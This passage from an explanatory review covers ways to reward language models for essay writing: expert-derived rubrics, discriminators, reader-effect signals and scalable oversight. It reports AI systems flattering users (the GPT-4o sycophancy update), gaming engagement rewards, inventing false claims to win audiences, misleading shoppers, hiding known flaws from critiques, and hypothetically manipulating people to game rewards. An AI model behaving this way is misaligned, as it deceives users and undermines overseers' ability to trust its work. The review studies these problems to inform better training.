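For stories, Li and colleagues learned the rubrics from out-of-copyright novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners, so they didn't need a model to choose the experts. They favoured less popular books because a model was less likely to have memorised them. The writing model read about 2,500 words and continued the story for about 300. One round of training raised Qwen's score from 2.8 to 8.2, compared with 10 for the novelist's own continuation. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 5, scored 6.8. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 19 to 1.

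Training also changed the prose in ways that the rubric didn't penalise:

| Feature | Novelists | Untrained | Trained on rubric | Trained on rubric and feature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Rubric score | 10 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The model's sentences were shorter than the novelists' before training and ten words longer afterwards. To correct this, the researchers had a program measure twelve such features. Each feature got full credit if it was within one standard deviation of the human passage, and progressively less beyond that. They then multiplied the rubric reward by the average credit. This brought the sentences back to about 20 words, but the judge gave this version of the model the same rubric score as the earlier one, although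 their sentences differed in length by more than a third.

For Wikipedia, the experts were the editors of articles with "featured" or "good" status, and the model received only an article's title and a section heading. Its score rose from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge used in training. With the same learned rubrics, GPT-5.6 scored human sections 2.6 points above Muse Spark's, but the training judge scored them only 1.1 points above, and Qwen3.5-27B scored them 1.2 points below. The grader therefore still limits the result when the criteria come from experts, because it has to recognise whether a text meets them. Missing knowledge probably mattered too, because a model can't learn the facts about an obscure subject from a score.

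### Making the real text more probable

Another kind of reward uses expert text without a judge. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. The model read an outline of the book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then reasoned about them and wrote a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the starting model calculated how probable the real next chapter was with and without the plan. The plan earned a reward if it made the chapter more probable.

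The calculation uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

improvement = (1 − perplexity with plan / perplexity without plan) × 100%

The reward for a plan was 0 if it improved perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for an improvement of up to 1%, 0.9 for up to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. For example, a plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7 improves it by 1.5%, so its reward is 0.9. Perplexity is an average over tokens, so this small change makes a chapter of 1,500 tokens about 7 billion times as probable.

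The training data came from only 22 recent novels. People who worked in creative writing compared chapters that the frozen model had written from different plans. They had an estimated 76.5% chance of preferring a chapter written from the trained model's plan to one written without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to one written from an untrained model's plan. The chance was 90% against a chapter by a model trained to imitate the novels, even though the researchers had cut off that model's most obvious repetitions. Each estimate is based on about 20 comparisons. The improvement in perplexity also correlated with readers' preferences (0.33), so it carries some information about quality. But in early tests readers almost always preferred the real chapter to any model's, and Gurung and Lapata left the real chapters out of the main comparison.

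A developer could do the same with essays by hiding everything after the opening and rewarding plans that make the author's argument more likely. But this treats the published argument as the only right one. If the author defends a ban on cars because of air pollution, a plan built on road deaths might lead to a better essay, but it would probably make the author's text less likely and so get no reward.

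### Training a model to spot the expert

A discriminator is a model that learns to distinguish expert texts from the writing model's. The writing model gets a reward when the discriminator classifies its text as an expert's. Both keep training, so the discriminator learns to detect the differences that remain between the writing model's texts and the experts'.

If the discriminator sees equal numbers of both kinds of text and learns perfectly, its estimate for a text with a certain feature is:

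probability of expert = frequency among experts / (frequency among experts + frequency in the model's texts)

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write stories that a language-model judge would prefer to popular human stories from Reddit. More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. If a discriminator saw only tone, and exactly half of the model's stories were ominous, an ominous story would earn 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = 0.17 and any other story would earn 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.50) = 0.64. Training would then make ominous stories rarer until they were 10% of the total, at which point every story would earn 0.5. This kind of reward can restore some of the variety that is lost when a grader scores texts one at a time.

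Damani and colleagues multiplied the two rewards, so a story earned the discriminator's estimate if the judge preferred it to a human story, and nothing otherwise. The model's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as evaluated by GPT-5.5, which wasn't used in training. Training on the judge's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but about 30% of those stories were overwritten, compared with almost none under the combined reward. Most of the gain in win rate came from the judge, since training on the discriminator alone, which rewarded matching the broad features of human stories, barely raised it.

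Discriminators also learn shortcuts. This one relied heavily on length when it was given whole stories, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. Damani and colleagues solved this by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone instead. These descriptions limit what the model can learn from the experts, because the discriminator can't reward a quality that they leave out.

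Cai and colleagues used a discriminator without a judge. It reads an expert's answer and the model's side by side, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. They found that a discriminator reading one answer at a time ends up guessing as the model approaches the experts, which makes the reward random and training unstable. A tie gives both the model and the discriminator a steady partial reward. In a poetry test judged by GPT-5, the trained 7-billion-parameter model's poems beat the experts' poems in 25.0% of comparisons. The figure was 5.9% for imitation, 3.9% for rewards based on the probability of the expert's poem, and 1.2% for the untrained model.

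Cai and colleagues tested this reward on mathematics problems, where they could compare it with a real check of correctness. The same model got 44.2% right before training, 57.5% after learning from expert answers with the discriminator, and 66.2% after training on correctness. Learning from experts produced about 60% of the gain from training on correctness. Nobody can calculate this share for essays, because they have no answer key.

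Such training is delicate because the two models have to improve at similar rates. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a discriminator that lags behind gives noisy rewards, which the writing model can exploit. To prevent this, its method updates the discriminator several times for each update of the writing model, keeps old examples in the discriminator's training data and caps extreme rewards.

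RL-XAR works on a similar principle, as its designers acknowledge. Its rubrics also distinguish expert writing from the current model's, but they use written criteria. A developer can read these and delete any that reward the wrong thing, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

### Fine-tuning on an author's books

Imitation did badly in several of these experiments, but the strongest evidence that a model can compete with expert writers comes from imitation without any reward. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), models and graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight of these graduates and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing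 which was which.

At first the models worked from instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage and a number below 1 means that they favoured the human one:

| Readers and question | AI with instructions | AI fine-tuned on the author |
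|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' verdict, with an estimated 58% chance that they would prefer the fine-tuned model's passage for its quality. For general readers, the chance was 70%. A commercial AI detector flagged 97% of the earlier passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to the removal of clichés and similar habits. The median cost was $81 per author, and fine-tuning on authors with more published text didn't produce better results.

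Unlike Meta's human tests, this one compared the model with expert writers and used readers who had no part in designing the method. But the experts were imitating famous authors, who didn't compete, and the model had just trained on everything the author in question had published. The passages were also short and their content was set in advance, so the test provides little evidence of whether a model can plan an essay or sustain an argument.

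Differences between the models may explain most of why this attempt at imitation succeeded and the others failed. The models that fell into repetition had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of them was trained on only 22 novels by different authors. GPT-4o could already write fluently, so it had less to learn from fine-tuning. A developer who has a strong model and knows whose prose to match can cheaply try fine-tuning before building a reward.

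### Whether the result can be superhuman

Meta announced RL-XAR in September 2026 in a blog post titled *Towards RL for Superhuman Text*, and Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) noted that the evidence for this claim included only 38 human judgements. All 38 compared the trained model with its untrained version, so they can't show that it writes as well as an expert, let alone better.

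Some rewards taken from expert writing discourage a model from writing better than the experts. A plan rewarded for predicting the author's text gets the highest reward when it leads to exactly that text. A discriminator's reward also favours matching the experts. Suppose that one expert essay in a hundred has a brilliant opening, and that the model learns to write one in every fifth essay. By the formula above, a discriminator that notices such openings gives them 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 0.05. The model would then lose reward for writing brilliant openings more often than the experts do.

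Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's estimate by another reward, which can overcome this limit. In programming, tests can push a model beyond human accuracy while the discriminator keeps its code looking like a person's. For essays, the other reward has to come from a grader, so the grader's ability to judge essays limits how much the model can improve.

Criteria learned from expert writing don't cap the reward at the expert's level. If experts write better than a model because they choose details more carefully, a model trained on that criterion might learn to choose even more carefully than they do. It could also improve by being more consistent. Every expert makes mistakes, and criteria learned from many experts might capture their shared strengths without their individual mistakes, much as the chess models beat the players they learned from by avoiding blunders.

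But the criteria come from differences between experts and a weaker model, and going further in the same direction may not keep improving the writing. For example, as the story model's sentences grew from 13 words towards the novelists' 17, its prose became closer to theirs, but the sentences kept growing to 27 words. A score of 11.3 where the expert gets 10 could reflect better writing or the same kind of overshoot.

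One could test whether a rubric works beyond the writing it was learned from by learning it only from competent writers and weaker models, then checking whether it ranks outstanding writers above competent ones. People who know the field would have to supply the ranking to compare against. If the rubric put the outstanding writers first, that would be some reason to trust it a little beyond its examples. Meta's comparison of good and bad papers doesn't test this, because its rubrics were learned from the best papers.

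The more direct test is to have independent experts who don't know the training criteria compare the model's essays with published ones. If they preferred the model's essays 60% of the time, it would take about 200 comparisons to have a good chance of distinguishing that from an even split. The published essays should include outstanding ones, since beating an average professional is a much weaker claim than beating the best.

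It would also matter which readers preferred the model. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model by a smaller margin than general readers did. If the margin kept shrinking as readers became more expert, the model's advantage would probably lie mainly in qualities that impress less practised readers. If the best critics still preferred the model, that would be good evidence that its prose was superhuman, but weaker evidence about the quality of its arguments, because critics can admire an essay without noticing that its reasoning is wrong.

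## Rewards taken from an essay's effect on readers

A developer can also reward an essay for its effect on readers instead of for an expert's opinion of it. Silver and Sutton, who argue for such grounded rewards, list many effects that could be used, including sales, visits, likes and exam results. For example, a developer could reward a program that teaches Spanish based on the learner's exam result, so nobody would have to recognise good teaching in advance.

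An essay has several effects, and some are much easier to measure than others:

| Effect | What enters the reward | Delay | Noise | Does it escape the grader's ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, clicks, reading time | Share of readers who react, or minutes spent | Minutes to days | High unless the audience is huge | Only for popularity |
| Changed opinions | Average shift in agreement with a claim | Minutes, or weeks for lasting shifts | High | For persuasiveness, not truth |
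| Understanding | Readers' scores on questions or tasks | An hour to months | Moderate | For whatever the test covers |
| Predictions | Accuracy of forecasts in the essay | Months or years | Very high for a single event | For claims that events can settle |
| Later judgement | Readers' ratings once they know more | Days to years | Moderate | Partly, because readers still judge |

### Votes and clicks

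Advertisers already measure how readers respond to a text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to rewrite advertisements, using clicks as the source of reward. The researchers collected old advertisements that had run with several texts but the same image and target audience, and trained a reward model to predict which text got more clicks per view. In a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers, the click rate was about 3.3% with the resulting model and about 3.1% with a model that had only imitated good advertisements. Clicks were still a substitute for purchases, which advertisers mostly want but which are too rare to give a clear signal.

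Votes on essays are harder to use because they also depend on the title, the author's reputation and the time of day. A website could remove these influences by showing readers different versions of an essay at random, but it would need a lot of readers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another Meta team rewarded a chatbot for replies likely to get a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Reliably telling a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.128% takes about 230,000 messages for each version, and most essays get far fewer readers than that.

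Both teams therefore trained a reward model on past reactions and used its predictions. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the average predicted score and the actual rate of hearts. That average covers 10,000 prompts, so the correlation doesn't show that the reward model can rank four replies to the same prompt.

Giving hearts a small weight in training raised their rate by 9.7% in a live test, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The chatbot became bubblier, and with too much weight on hearts it started adding closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the model could earn more hearts by saying goodbye.

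OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and said that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

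OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues warn, however, that long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps coming back, can be much harder to predict from a reply.

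Using readers' votes as the reward does little to remove the limit that a grader puts on the result, because a vote is also a grade, given by a reader who may know little about the subject. Reading time records behavior rather than opinion, but a model can increase it by taking longer to get to the point.

### Winning an audience with false claims

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what a model learns from competing for an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, election messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The models were instructed to stay truthful. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different life stories, each of whom compared two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the messages that most of this audience preferred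 and, in the version shown here, to predict the audience's comments as well. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Comparisons won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
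| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The abstract makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. It pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where false claims almost tripled. For example, one post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78.

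Llama's posts became more accurate. When El and Zou used a second simulated audience, defined by traits such as age and income, false claims in election messages didn't rise on average. So competing for an audience doesn't always make a model less honest. But the reward didn't discourage invention, because the simulated audience never saw the source material. Real readers sometimes know enough to notice a false claim. They shared the simulated customers' taste to some extent, choosing the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

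### Changed opinions

A developer could measure persuasion more directly by asking readers how far they agree with a ban on private cars before and after they read the essay. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that measured persuasion this way, in which 76,977 British adults talked with language models that tried to change their minds on political issues. The researchers used 56,283 of these conversations to train a reward model that predicted the change in opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

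For two open models, choosing replies this way moved opinions by an extra 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. Models persuaded people more when they made more checkable claims, but the training and prompting methods that made them more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Most participants in the study had conversations, which moved opinions by about ten points. A 200-word written message, which is closer to an essay, moved them by about seven. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. A developer who wanted to reward lasting persuasion would therefore have to measure a much smaller effect. If the difference between two essays shrank to 40% of its original size and the noise stayed the same, detecting it would take about six times as many readers.

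Rewarding an essay for changing readers' minds avoids one limit of a human grader, because an argument can earn a high reward even if no expert expected it to work. But a false argument that persuades equally well earns the same reward. If the developer knows the right answer, they can reward the essay only for moving readers towards it, which makes the measurement a test of what readers have learned.

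### A test that readers have not seen

Suppose the prompt is "Explain why a positive result from a good medical test can still be more likely wrong than right". An essay could use the example of a disease that affects one person in 100, and a test that detects 90% of ill people but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 9 of the 10 ill people test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 positive results, about 8%, are right.

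Before training, a few experts write a large pool of questions that apply this idea to new cases, such as spam filters and airport scanners. Each question has a definite answer. The model sees only the prompt and writes four essays. A hundred randomly chosen readers read each essay, put it away and answer ten questions from the pool. The essay's reward is their average score. Another hundred people answer the questions without reading an essay, to show how much people already know.

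The results might look like this:

| Essay | Average score out of 10 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: gives a recipe for the calculation | 7.0 | +1.18 |
| B: follows 1,000 imaginary patients | 6.6 | +0.78 |
| C: derives the general formula | 5.0 | −0.78 |
| D: tells the story of one misdiagnosed patient | 4.6 | −1.18 |
| No essay | 4.0 | – |

A statistician might have given C the best mark for its rigour, and an editor might have preferred D. Training makes A and B more probable because readers learned more from them. No one has to recognise why, so the reward can avoid the limit set by a grader's judgment. It still has a limit, because once readers of every essay get all ten questions right, all the advantages are zero.

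The scores are noisy. If individual readers' scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the difference between two essays' averages has a standard error of 0.35. The gap of 1.6 between B and C is clear, but the gap of 0.4 between A and B could be due to chance, and reliably detecting a true difference of 0.4 would take about 600 readers per essay. Training can average out some of this noise over many prompts, but a run with nine million answers, like Shao and colleagues', would need 900 million readings at 100 per essay. In practice the developer would have to train a reward model to predict the test scores, and the essay-writing model trained on those predictions can exploit their errors.

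The test also misses a lot. Readers of A may be able to do the sum without knowing why it works, so they might not see that a second, independent test would help. The participants had agreed to finish reading, but other people might give up on A after a paragraph and read D to the end. The test doesn't measure whether readers still understand the idea a month later, or whether the essay is a pleasure to read.

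A model could raise its reward without explaining anything better. It never sees the questions, but it gradually learns what they are like from its rewards. If essays that mention spam filters keep getting higher rewards, the model will learn to include a worked example about spam filters. It could also drop every qualification the questions don't test. If the questions are multiple-choice, it could tell readers to pick a lower number than they expect.

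It could even teach something false. A reader who learns that "positive results are usually wrong" will answer correctly whenever the condition is rare, but will get questions about common conditions wrong. If half the people tested are ill, 90% of the positive results in this example are right.

The experts can add such questions, replace the pool regularly and test some readers again after a month, but they can't ask about something they haven't thought of. The banker in the earlier example didn't consider a housing crash when rating trades, and wouldn't have put one in an exam either. The developer still depends on expert judgement, but uses it to decide what readers should be able to do, not to tell two excellent essays apart. This is a real improvement for essays on medical statistics. It helps less for an essay on banning cars, because a test can check whether readers know the facts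 and can state both sides, but can't determine which side they should take.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, ran an experiment close to this one. They took trivia questions with known answers and turned each into a broad request for a paragraph on the subject. Llama 2 7B wrote the paragraph from that request. A reader then saw the original question and used the paragraph to assign a probability to each possible answer. The reward was:

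reward = log(probability the reader gave to the right answer)

A reader who assigns the right answer a probability of 90% earns the model a reward of −0.11, one who assigns it 60% earns −0.51, and one who assigns it 10% earns −2.30. This reward encourages honesty about uncertainty. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the model's candidate is right 60% of the time. If the model conveys 60% confidence, its average reward is −0.67. If it conveys 90%, the average falls to −0.98, because the penalty for being confidently wrong is so large.

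Using people as readers throughout training would have been slow, so Band and colleagues trained a substitute reader to imitate the forecasts of a larger language model. They added a KL penalty to keep the writing model from exploiting the substitute. In later tests, the training carried over to human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew. Their confidence matched their accuracy much better than with paragraphs from a model trained only to state correct answers, and they were right at least as often.

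The paragraphs weren't necessarily good prose. In an example about a Formula One designer, almost every sentence includes a confidence level, such as "I estimate with 75% confidence". The reward doesn't encourage more graceful writing. The researchers also found that their models made more claims that were correct but imprecise, which raised measured accuracy in biographies. Vague claims are easier to get right, so an essay full of them could score well for accuracy while telling the reader very little.

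### Predictions that come true

The same formula works for questions that nobody can answer yet. An essay on a new congestion charge could give a probability that traffic will fall by at least a tenth within a year, and the reward would be calculated when the figures come out. An essay written in 2007 that gave a high probability to a housing crash would have scored well, so this kind of reward can favour correct forecasts that most experts disagree with at the time.

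Waiting a year for each reward is impractical, although a developer can shorten the wait by using events that happened after the model's training data ends. Noise is a bigger problem, because even a good forecaster is often wrong about a single event. Suppose each event in a series has a 60% chance of happening, and one model assigns 60% while another assigns 70%. Distinguishing the two models reliably by their average log scores would take about 700 independent events.

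If the model chooses its own predictions, it can pick safe ones, so someone else has to set the questions. A correct forecast is also weak evidence that the argument behind it is sound. An essay that predicts a fall in traffic for a bad reason can get the same reward as one that correctly explains the cause. Many essays, including most literary and moral ones, make no prediction that can be checked against events.

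### Asking readers again later

Readers can rate an essay again after they have seen the results of following its advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chatbots that give shopping advice. With ordinary feedback, a customer rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, and the chatbot can raise that rating by making the customer too optimistic. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and a chatbot trained on such ratings falsely claimed that two of the options had it.

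Liang and colleagues instead show the evaluator an outcome before asking for a rating. A language model played the customer, decided what to buy, was told whether the product met the requirement, and then compared two chatbots' service. The outcome came from product information that the chatbot couldn't change, so false promises no longer helped it. They argue that this works even if the simulated outcomes are somewhat inaccurate, as long as the outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot said.

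They then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

Actual benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

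Essays rarely have such a clear outcome. Someone who follows an essay's advice on choosing a pension may not know for decades whether it was good. For an argument about cars, the nearest equivalent might be to ask readers whether the essay still convinces them a month later, after they have discussed it and read other views. This would probably catch some flattery and melodrama. But a reader who never meets a good objection will still admire a bad argument, so this reward may raise the limit on essay quality without removing it.

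### Choosing what to measure

Silver and Sutton recognise that no single signal will suit every user, so they propose a reward function that selects and combines signals for each goal. For someone who wants to get fit, it could combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would say how satisfied they were, and their feedback would adjust the combination. A little human judgement could then guide much more learning from measured results. For writing, this might mean using readers' test scores to reward a textbook chapter and their later ratings to reward a personal essay.

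The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, objects that a capable enough AI could exploit all the signals that paper lists. It could raise a step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or a Spanish exam mark by bribing the examiner. He argues that letting users choose how to combine the signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something harmful. User satisfaction can be exploited too, because an AI could pressure or manipulate people into reporting it.

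In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, David Silver answers that a system guided by human well-being would notice people's distress and change course. He adds that this needs an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that distress is one more measurement, and that an AI could lower it by changing the people or how they report their distress.

Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that make long-term plans and act in the world. A model that only writes essays can't bribe an examiner, though it can fill an essay with tips for passing the exam. He also accepts that developers can currently watch for bad behaviour, change the reward and train again. Several imperfect signals may be enough to do this. A test score would reveal that a flattering essay taught readers nothing, and a later rating might reveal that an essay taught them only how to pass the test. But someone still has to notice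 bad writing that does well on every signal. With GPT-4o, the user ratings and automatic tests were both favourable, and the only warning before release came from experts who had spent time with the model.

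## Helping a grader judge work above its own level

Even when an essay's effect on readers has been measured, someone must still decide whether its argument is sound and whether it is worth reading. In assisted grading, a person makes that decision with the help of tools, critiques or opposing arguments that reveal what they would have missed. The wider field is called scalable oversight. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview published by Filan, Leike defined it as a set of techniques that use AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks.

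The teacher in the earlier example gave every essay above 6 the same mark, so four essays with true qualities of 7, 8, 9 and 9 all got a 6 and the model learned nothing. Suppose a helper points out two mistakes in the first essay and one in the second, and the teacher checks them, agrees, and takes off a mark for each. The grades become 4, 5, 6 and 6, and the advantages become −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90, the same as a perfect grader would have given. The teacher's standard hasn't changed, because they would always have marked down those mistakes if they had noticed them. But a list of faults can't separate two faultless essays, so a helper would sometimes have to point out strengths too.

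### A novelist with a team of readers

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) considers how to train a model to write fantasy novels. A 100,000-word novel takes almost seven hours to read at an ordinary speed, and a method like GRPO needs several novels for each prompt. The paper proposes using helper models to summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. A person then reads these reports and rewards the model that wrote the novel.

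Each report covers one aspect of the book and is much shorter than a novel, so it is easier to produce. Leike and colleagues thought most educated people could do the helpers' work themselves. People need to be able to judge the reports to train the helpers, and they can grade a plot summary by comparing it with a chapter or two.

The proposal assumes that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues accept that this fails for yes-or-no questions, since checking the answer can be as hard as finding it, but they argue that the assumption holds when the answer comes with an explanation. Essays consist largely of explanation, which is a reason to try the method on them.

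### Helpers that need helpers

Some helpers do tasks that people can't grade unaided. For these, Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling. People train a first model on tasks they can judge, use it to help them judge a second model on harder tasks, and use the second to help them judge a third. For essays, the first model might check whether a quotation appears in the book cited. With its help, a person could train a second model to assess whether the essay represents that book fairly, and then use the second to help train a third to assess whether the essay's reply to the book succeeds.

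With each level, the person does a smaller share of the checking and has to trust the models with the rest. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) called knowing when to trust a helper a core open problem. A model might be better than its trainers at recognising which tasks they can check, and might do careless work on the tasks they can't.

Like the criteria in a rubric, the helpers' tasks have to cover everything that matters, because good dialogue adds nothing to the reward if no helper evaluates it. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another look for omissions. The division also mustn't be circular. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example of a plan to solve climate change. Judging it raises economic questions, and answering those may require predictions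 about climate change.

Another open question is whether errors build up from one level to the next. Suppose each level gives the right verdict 95% of the time when the help from below is right, and an error at any level spoils the final result. After five levels, the final verdict is right only 77% of the time. If three helpers vote at every level and make independent mistakes, the figure rises to 96%. Leike and colleagues suggest such groups of models as one way to reduce errors. But copies of one model make many of the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

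### Dividing up a philosophy essay

Suppose a model writes a 5,000-word essay arguing that breaking a promise to a dead person wrongs nobody. Helpers could divide the evaluation like this:

| Part | What a helper can supply | What the grader still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The cited passage beside the essay's account of it | Whether the account is fair |
| Validity | A short list of premises, with the step that fails | Whether the list is faithful and the step really fails |
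| Consistency | Two sentences that use "wrong" in different senses | Whether the argument depends on the difference |
| Originality | Earlier works with a similar argument | Whether anything new remains |
| Importance | Other questions that the argument affects | How much those questions matter |
| Style | Unclear or hackneyed sentences | Whether the essay is good to read |

The first three parts divide well because the helper can direct the grader to something short. A grader who would never have noticed the shift in the meaning of "wrong" can see it when the two sentences are side by side. The helper can show that an argument isn't original by finding one earlier paper that makes it, but a failed search may mean only that the helper searched badly. On importance, the helper can save the grader some reading, but the grader still has to make the hard judgement. Dividing the work may harm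 the judgement of style most, since a summary of an essay leaves out the prose.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, make the similar objection that in AI safety research, some of the smaller questions will still need judgement, and experts will disagree about them. Dividing the work helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true.

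They also warn about combining the helpers' reports. As with a panel of graders, five favourable reports are much weaker evidence if all five helpers worked from the same mistaken summary of the thesis, and the grader can't easily tell whether they did.

Bowkis and colleagues are more optimistic about writing, which they class as a vague task that people can still supervise reliably. That is plausible for fluency and tone, but much less so for the philosophy essay, where the grader mostly has to judge the argument.

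One person may not know enough to judge every part of an essay. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines judgements from specialists who can each rule out a wrong answer in their own field but can't identify the right one. It estimates a model's accuracy from many of these partial judgements and a few complete ones. The method works for questions with a fixed set of answers, which essays don't have, but a historian could still reject an essay's account of ancient burial customs without having a view on its ethical argument.

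The best evidence that help improves essay marking comes from a university course. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) describes FeedbackWriter, a system that suggests comments to teaching assistants, who can accept, edit or reject them. In a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, students revised their essays better after assisted feedback than after feedback from people alone. The suggestions covered every item in a detailed rubric that the instructors had refined. But the trial measured how useful the comments were, and useful comments don't guarantee more accurate grades.

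### Critiques

The simplest kind of help is a critique, in which a model describes what is wrong with the work. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used critiques written by people to train a model to critique summaries of stories and articles. Each summary covered one aspect of the text, such as its setting. Evaluators then looked for as many flaws as they could in a summary, some alone and others with eight of the model's critiques. When the same model had written the summaries, evaluators found flaws in 54% of them without critiques and 78% with critiques. The average rating of these summaries was 5.6 out of 7 without critiques and 4.9 with them.

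The model's help might have led evaluators to raise invalid objections, so those figures alone don't show that they judged better. The researchers therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw meant to be hard to find. Evaluators found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers of these summaries considered 73% of the unaided criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound.

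Leike recommends this design as a general test of assistance. Researchers insert a flaw into a real answer, show people either version, and measure whether help makes them better at finding the flaw. This works for essays too, because the person who reversed a premise knows which premise it was. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that people may learn to detect the alteration instead of the flaw. They might, for example, notice that an inserted sentence is in a slightly different voice.

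A model might also detect a flaw but leave it out of its critique. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries, then chose between them in two ways. One method used the model's estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The other used the model's written critiques, after people had judged how serious the flaws were. The first method picked better summaries, so the model's estimates contained information about quality that its critiques didn't convey. The gap was about the same in larger models.

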